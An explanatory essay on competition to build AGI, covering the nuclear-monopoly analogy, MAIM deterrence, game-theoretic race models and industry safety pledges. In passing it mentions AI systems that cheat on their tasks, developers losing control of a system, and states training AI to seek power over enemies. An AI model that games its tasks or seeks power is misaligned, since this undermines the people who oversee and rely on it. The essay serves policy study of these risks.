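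The Gulf War also shows that a stronger military can fail to find its targets. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, found that planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing started and eight when it ended. Inspectors later found more than 20 sites connected with Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. They could dismantle the programme because the ceasefire required Iraq to admit them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China has hundreds.

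### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Between the two tests, the American government tried several ways to prevent a rival bomb.

One approach was to control the supply of uranium. During the war, the United States and Britain had set up a joint trust to buy up ore around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because it lacked good ore. Soviet engineers used uranium captured in Germany and poorer ore from central Asia and eastern Europe.

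The United States also tried diplomacy. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up its own veto.

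Both sides kept working while they negotiated. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. The Soviet Union started its first nuclear reactor on 25 December, just before the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan had no effect.

Some Americans wanted to use force while only the United States had atomic weapons. In early 1946 Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. President Truman rejected preventive war, but some officers kept calling for it after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for saying publicly that he could destroy the Soviet bomb programme in a week.

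An American attack on the Soviet Union during the US nuclear monopoly might not have worked. The United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, and at that point only about 30 of its aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. American planners also knew little about where the Soviet Union was building its bomb.

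The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not even make the Soviet Union cautious. In June 1948 the Soviets blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and they kept the blockade going for almost a year.

Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly but did not end it on their own. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. By common estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so the monopoly might have lasted five or six years without it. The United States also published an official account of its project in August 1945, from which other countries could learn which approaches had worked. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train thousands of people. It could do this because it was a large state with good physicists and nobody stopped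 it.

In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one that August, ending the American nuclear monopoly. The United States learned of the test only when an aircraft picked up radioactive dust a few days later.

### Where the comparison with AGI fails

In some ways the first developer of AGI would be in a weaker position than the United States was in 1945. The United States had one serious rival and a four-year lead, while the leading AI developer in late 2026 had about a dozen rivals, several of them only weeks or months behind. Unlike an AI company, the US government also had an army and did not have to sell its bombs to fund their development. Stolen model weights are also easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because a thief needs only enough chips to run the model, while a spy with the design still needed plutonium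 to build a bomb.

AGI could also give its owner a much greater advantage than the bomb gave the United States. AGI could speed up research on its own successor and on many kinds of weapon at once, whereas atomic bombs did not help scientists design better bombs. If that research produced defences against nuclear missiles, a four-year monopoly on AGI could be far more dangerous to rivals than the American nuclear monopoly was.

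The comparison is most useful as a warning that the leader would need to know a lot about its rivals. Even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could not be sure of stopping the Soviet Union, because it could not find the Soviet factories and had misjudged Soviet progress by four years. An AGI project could be harder to find, since a training run leaves no radioactive dust, although a very large data centre is hard to hide.

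### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival state may not wait for the leader to get that far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

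The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate and destroy it. MAIM would deter a state from trying to build superintelligence because the state would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

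Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the position of the major AI powers. A rival trying to build superintelligence might succeed and dominate everyone, or it might lose control of its system. Either outcome would be far worse for a state than the consequences of sabotaging the project, and large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. For the same reason, Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a secret American project to build superintelligence first. It would need an enormous data centre that China would almost certainly notice, and they do not expect China to wait for the result.

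They propose several ways to make the threat of sabotage less likely to start a war. States should make clear which projects they consider dangerous and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. They should build their largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could reassure states that a rival's data centre was doing ordinary work.

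If MAIM worked, the first developer could not use AGI to stop foreign rivals, because a foreign state would sabotage its project first. But sabotage would be hard while several developers are at a similar level. Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, so China would have to delay every leading American developer by about that long to catch up. If it disabled only Anthropic's data centres, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead. The United States would face a similar problem with China's many developers.

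### Whether the threat would work

MIRI thinks MAIM depends on other states being able to detect AI progress while sabotage could still prevent smarter-than-human AI. This would be hard if research speeds up. A rival intelligence service might need months to learn what a company is using internally and persuade its government to act, and during an intelligence explosion the company's system could improve enormously in that time.

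AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal suggests. Wrongly detecting a bid for dominance or missing a real one would be dangerous. If an intelligence service watched 20 large data centres, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each one every year, it would raise one false alarm a year on average, and each could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. Waiting for stronger evidence would reduce false alarms but increase the chance of missing a real bid.

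Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotaging large data centres would not stop people from improving algorithms and chips, and that developers may learn to train models across many smaller sites. MAIM could therefore slow AI development but probably could not halt it permanently. They also argue that the threat works only if every major government already believes in it, because a leader who did not think AI was so dangerous, or did not expect rivals to attack, would go ahead anyway.

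Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that if AI companies' security improved enough to stop cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could enforce MAIM only by threatening to bomb data centres. A government might then fire missiles at a site because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system there. States might also train their AI systems to seek power over their enemies, which could make those systems more dangerous to everyone. On the other hand, any delay caused by MAIM would leave more time for safety research. They cannot tell whether MAIM or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war, and they think deterrence deserves more study as a temporary measure. Wildeford is more sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

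*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an AI Frontiers defence of the proposal, replies that building superintelligence creates the danger of conflict whether or not states adopt MAIM, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. This is persuasive as a prediction, since a government that feared permanent defeat might well attack without any agreed doctrine, but less so as a reason to expect stability. In 1949 the United States had strong reasons to fear a Soviet bomb, but it neither attacked nor knew how close the bomb was.

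States could also agree to stop together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people continue to use current, safe systems. If governments agreed to inspections, they would have less need to guess what was happening inside each other's data centres. The leading developer would have to stop along with its rivals. Baruch's plan failed because neither side would give up its advantage first, and a country leading in AI might be just as reluctant.

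## How rivals respond when they expect to be shut out

The first developer's power to exclude others could change how everyone behaves long before anyone has AGI. A company that expects to sell its own system a few months after the winner has time to finish its safety tests. If it expects the winner to take its chips, have its model banned or disable its data centres, it would gain almost nothing by finishing second, so it has a reason to skip the tests. Several formal models estimate how much extra risk developers would take in that position. The actions of companies and governments in 2025 and 2026 only partly fit these models.

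### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome:

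chance of disaster = 1 − the winner's s

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues use e to represent hostility, but expecting to be shut out would have the same effect. A company that could still sell its system after losing would have a low e, while one that expected the winner to shut it down would have an e close to 1.

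Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower, and each values a rival's safe success half as much as its own (e = 0.5). If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.1. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it nearly a 50% chance of success, worth nearly 0.5. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower takes the risk.

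The leader therefore has to lower its own safety until the follower no longer gains by undercutting it. This happens at 0.6, where winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the follower. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities,

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the follower expects to lose everything, e rises to 1. The leader's safety then falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, even though neither team's capability has changed. A leader that seems likely to block its rivals must take more risks to stay ahead.

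The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

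More teams and more enmity increase the risk in every row. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are the safest, partly because none of them knows that it is behind or that a rival is close. However, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With capabilities between 0 and 6 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut their safety in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

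In late 2026 the two leading developers' best public AI models were roughly level. Taken literally, the theoretical model predicts that developers this evenly matched would take almost no safety precautions. That is too pessimistic, because the model leaves out customers, courts and employees, who can all punish a careless company. It also assumes that every precaution slows development, although an AI system that cheats on its tasks is both less useful and less safe.

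### When racing stops being the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler game in which two countries each decide whether to race. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise them three times. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, because only the order of the payoffs matters.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
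|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' assumptions | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With more risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With less chance of dominating the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first version, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The second version makes a mutual race more dangerous, but both countries still race, because a country gets 1 by racing against a rival that races and 0 by holding back.

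The third version lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. If its rival holds back, a country now does no better by racing than by holding back too. Racing is therefore no longer strictly dominant, but it is never the worse choice, and a country that saw even a small chance of its rival racing would do better to race.

Only the fourth version gives a country a positive reason to hold back, and even then the country has to trust its rival. If the numbers were exact, it should hold back when it thought its rival was more than one-third likely to do the same.

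The third version also seems incomplete, because if the winner cannot dominate the loser, the loser should presumably get more than 0. If the loser got 2, holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. The loser's payoff can therefore matter as much as the size of the prize.

### Whether fear of catastrophe slows anyone down

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, include the loser's payoff directly. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either speeds up by neglecting safety, both pay a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. A careful country has a chance x, less than one half, of beating one that speeds up. Speeding up against a careful rival is worthwhile if

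(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. Suppose A is 100, x is 0.2 and c is 20, so the extra chance of winning is 0.3. If the winner can withhold most of the benefits from the loser, B might be 20. The left side is then 24, which is more than c, and both countries speed up. If the loser gets 60, the left side is 12, which is less than c, and two careful countries have no reason to speed up.

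Even then, a country that expects its rival to speed up should speed up too, because in this model one racer creates all the risk of catastrophe and a second adds none. If a second racer made catastrophe much more likely, holding back could be the better choice.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose a lasting strategy and AGI has some chance of arriving in each period. Until it arrives, they earn ordinary returns on their AI. With B at 20, speeding up brings a net gain of 4 if AGI arrives. To offset that gain, careful development needs to earn about 0.2 more per period if the chance of arrival is 5% per period, and 4 more if the chance is 50%. An agreement that works while AGI is far away could therefore collapse as AGI gets close.

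Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a bleaker conclusion using a model of when to deploy AGI. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to anyone else. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 50% chance that it causes a catastrophe costing each side 200. The first to deploy can expect

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60

The side that lets its rival go first has an expected payoff of −100, so it would rather deploy than wait, even though deploying is a very bad bet. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 400, the expected payoffs would fall to −160 for going first and −200 for waiting, so going first would still be better by 40. Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region".

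Tan compares going first with letting an equally dangerous rival go first, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out. That harm matters in RAND's game because a country that speeds up gives up the chance that both countries will be careful. A developer's position therefore depends on whether it thinks holding back would lead anyone else to do the same. If it is sure that its rival will deploy regardless, fear of catastrophe will not stop the developer from deploying too.

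Tan adds that a developer may believe its own system is safer than its rival's, which gives it another reason to go first. That reason grows with the size of the catastrophe it fears. Monitoring can also backfire late in the race, because a country that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

In both models, developers have less reason to hurry if the loser gets more. In the example from Tan's model, going first and going second are both worth −80 if the loser is guaranteed 40% of AGI's value. Tan also suggests making the winner liable for a catastrophe, for instance by having it put money in escrow. The money would have to be set aside beforehand because a court might be unable to collect it after a global disaster.

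### What companies and governments have done

Companies competing for customers also hurry, even if none of them fears being permanently shut out. Better evidence of a race to AGI would be a developer spending money or sacrificing safety in ways that do little to win customers.

Releases have become more frequent. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 8 flagship models from seven developers in 2023, an average of 38 days apart, and 24 in 2025, an average of 14 days apart. Some of this change came from new entrants such as xAI and Moonshot. Seven developers that each released a model every 14 weeks would together release one every 14 days on average.

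*Plotting AI model release cadence*, from June 2026, tests the claim that only Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models faster, which could be because they were using AI to develop AI. It finds that two developers were speeding up and three were not. But the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, so more frequent releases mostly meant smaller improvements. Fear of being shut out should have made the other three hurry too, though they may have lacked the means.

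Safety testing has become shorter at least once. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made its checks more efficient. Ordinary competition could also explain the change, because rivals overtake top models quickly.

Companies' use of their internal models is more revealing, because no customer is waiting for those models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said companies had often not deployed safeguards internally. This is only moderate evidence of racing, because a company might well omit them either to improve its next model sooner or because it trusted its employees.

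Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). At the frontier's usual pace, models gain about 1.6 points on Epoch's index in six weeks, so the delay could lose Anthropic a close contest with OpenAI. A company that expected the winner to shut it out would be unlikely to take that risk unless it thought the model was too dangerous to train.

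Researchers disagree about whether the United States and China are racing. Tan describes a "full-blown AI arms race" and points to US chip controls and China's heavy state investment in data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, noting that there is much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and that the United States loosened its chip controls several times. They also find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the talk of a race comes from the American technology industry, which may benefit from it.

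An October paper warns that this talk could start a real race, because each government may conclude that it has to keep up. A November rule has since tightened restrictions on renting chips abroad, which gave Chinese developers a new reason to expect to be shut out.

China's spending on chips is partly a response to American controls. In May 2024, less than two years after the first broad controls, it set up a third state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two funds together. But China set up the first fund in 2014 and the second in 2019, so it would probably have spent a lot without the controls.

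The Chinese government's resistance to imports of Nvidia chips is stronger evidence that exclusion can lead a rival to make itself independent, even if this slows it down for a few years. A country determined to reach AGI first would buy every chip it could get. Turning away better chips leaves Chinese developers with less compute, which makes sense mainly if the government expects the United States to cut off the supply later.

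### What an agreement would need

Developers that cannot block each other could instead agree to slow down or share the benefits. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders told Axios the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. An agreement would have to make coming second tolerable and cheating unprofitable.

A windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits from AI, could make second place tolerable. But a company or country that could block everyone else might also be able to ignore that promise, so outsiders would need leverage over it, such as control of chips it still needed.

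Penalties could make cheating unprofitable. In the RAND example with B at 20, a country gains 4 by speeding up while its rival stays careful. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 8 to outweigh that gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement on major powers.

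Inspectors also need something they can check without learning the developers' secrets. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. It could continue training, since a ban on training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the auditor would still need access to the developer's computers to find out which models the developer was using.

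Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which regulators could extend. If a new model made research 1.8 times as fast as before, as in METR's small trial, a 14-day wait would delay progress by about six days. A 90-day wait would delay it by about 40 days, nearly as long as a typical top model stays in first place. Anthropic can probably manage the short wait alone, but it would want its rivals to accept the long one too.

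OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry a few hours after Amodei's announcement. InfoQ quotes a critic who thought both companies wanted government protection before they had to compete with Google, open models or China. Stokel-Walker (2026) also points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their sales. The suspicion is reasonable, but Amodei's waiting period would apply to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would restrict the leading companies first.

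Any agreement would also have to cover enough developers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis had proposed one in July, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Joint testing could help these companies trust each other, but if they used it to jointly hold back models, they would probably need government protection from competition law. Chinese developers could also use the delay to catch up.

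The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a wider membership but requires less of its members. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could help developers avoid repeating each other's accidents, but a signatory that feared exclusion could train its next model as fast as it liked without breaking these promises.
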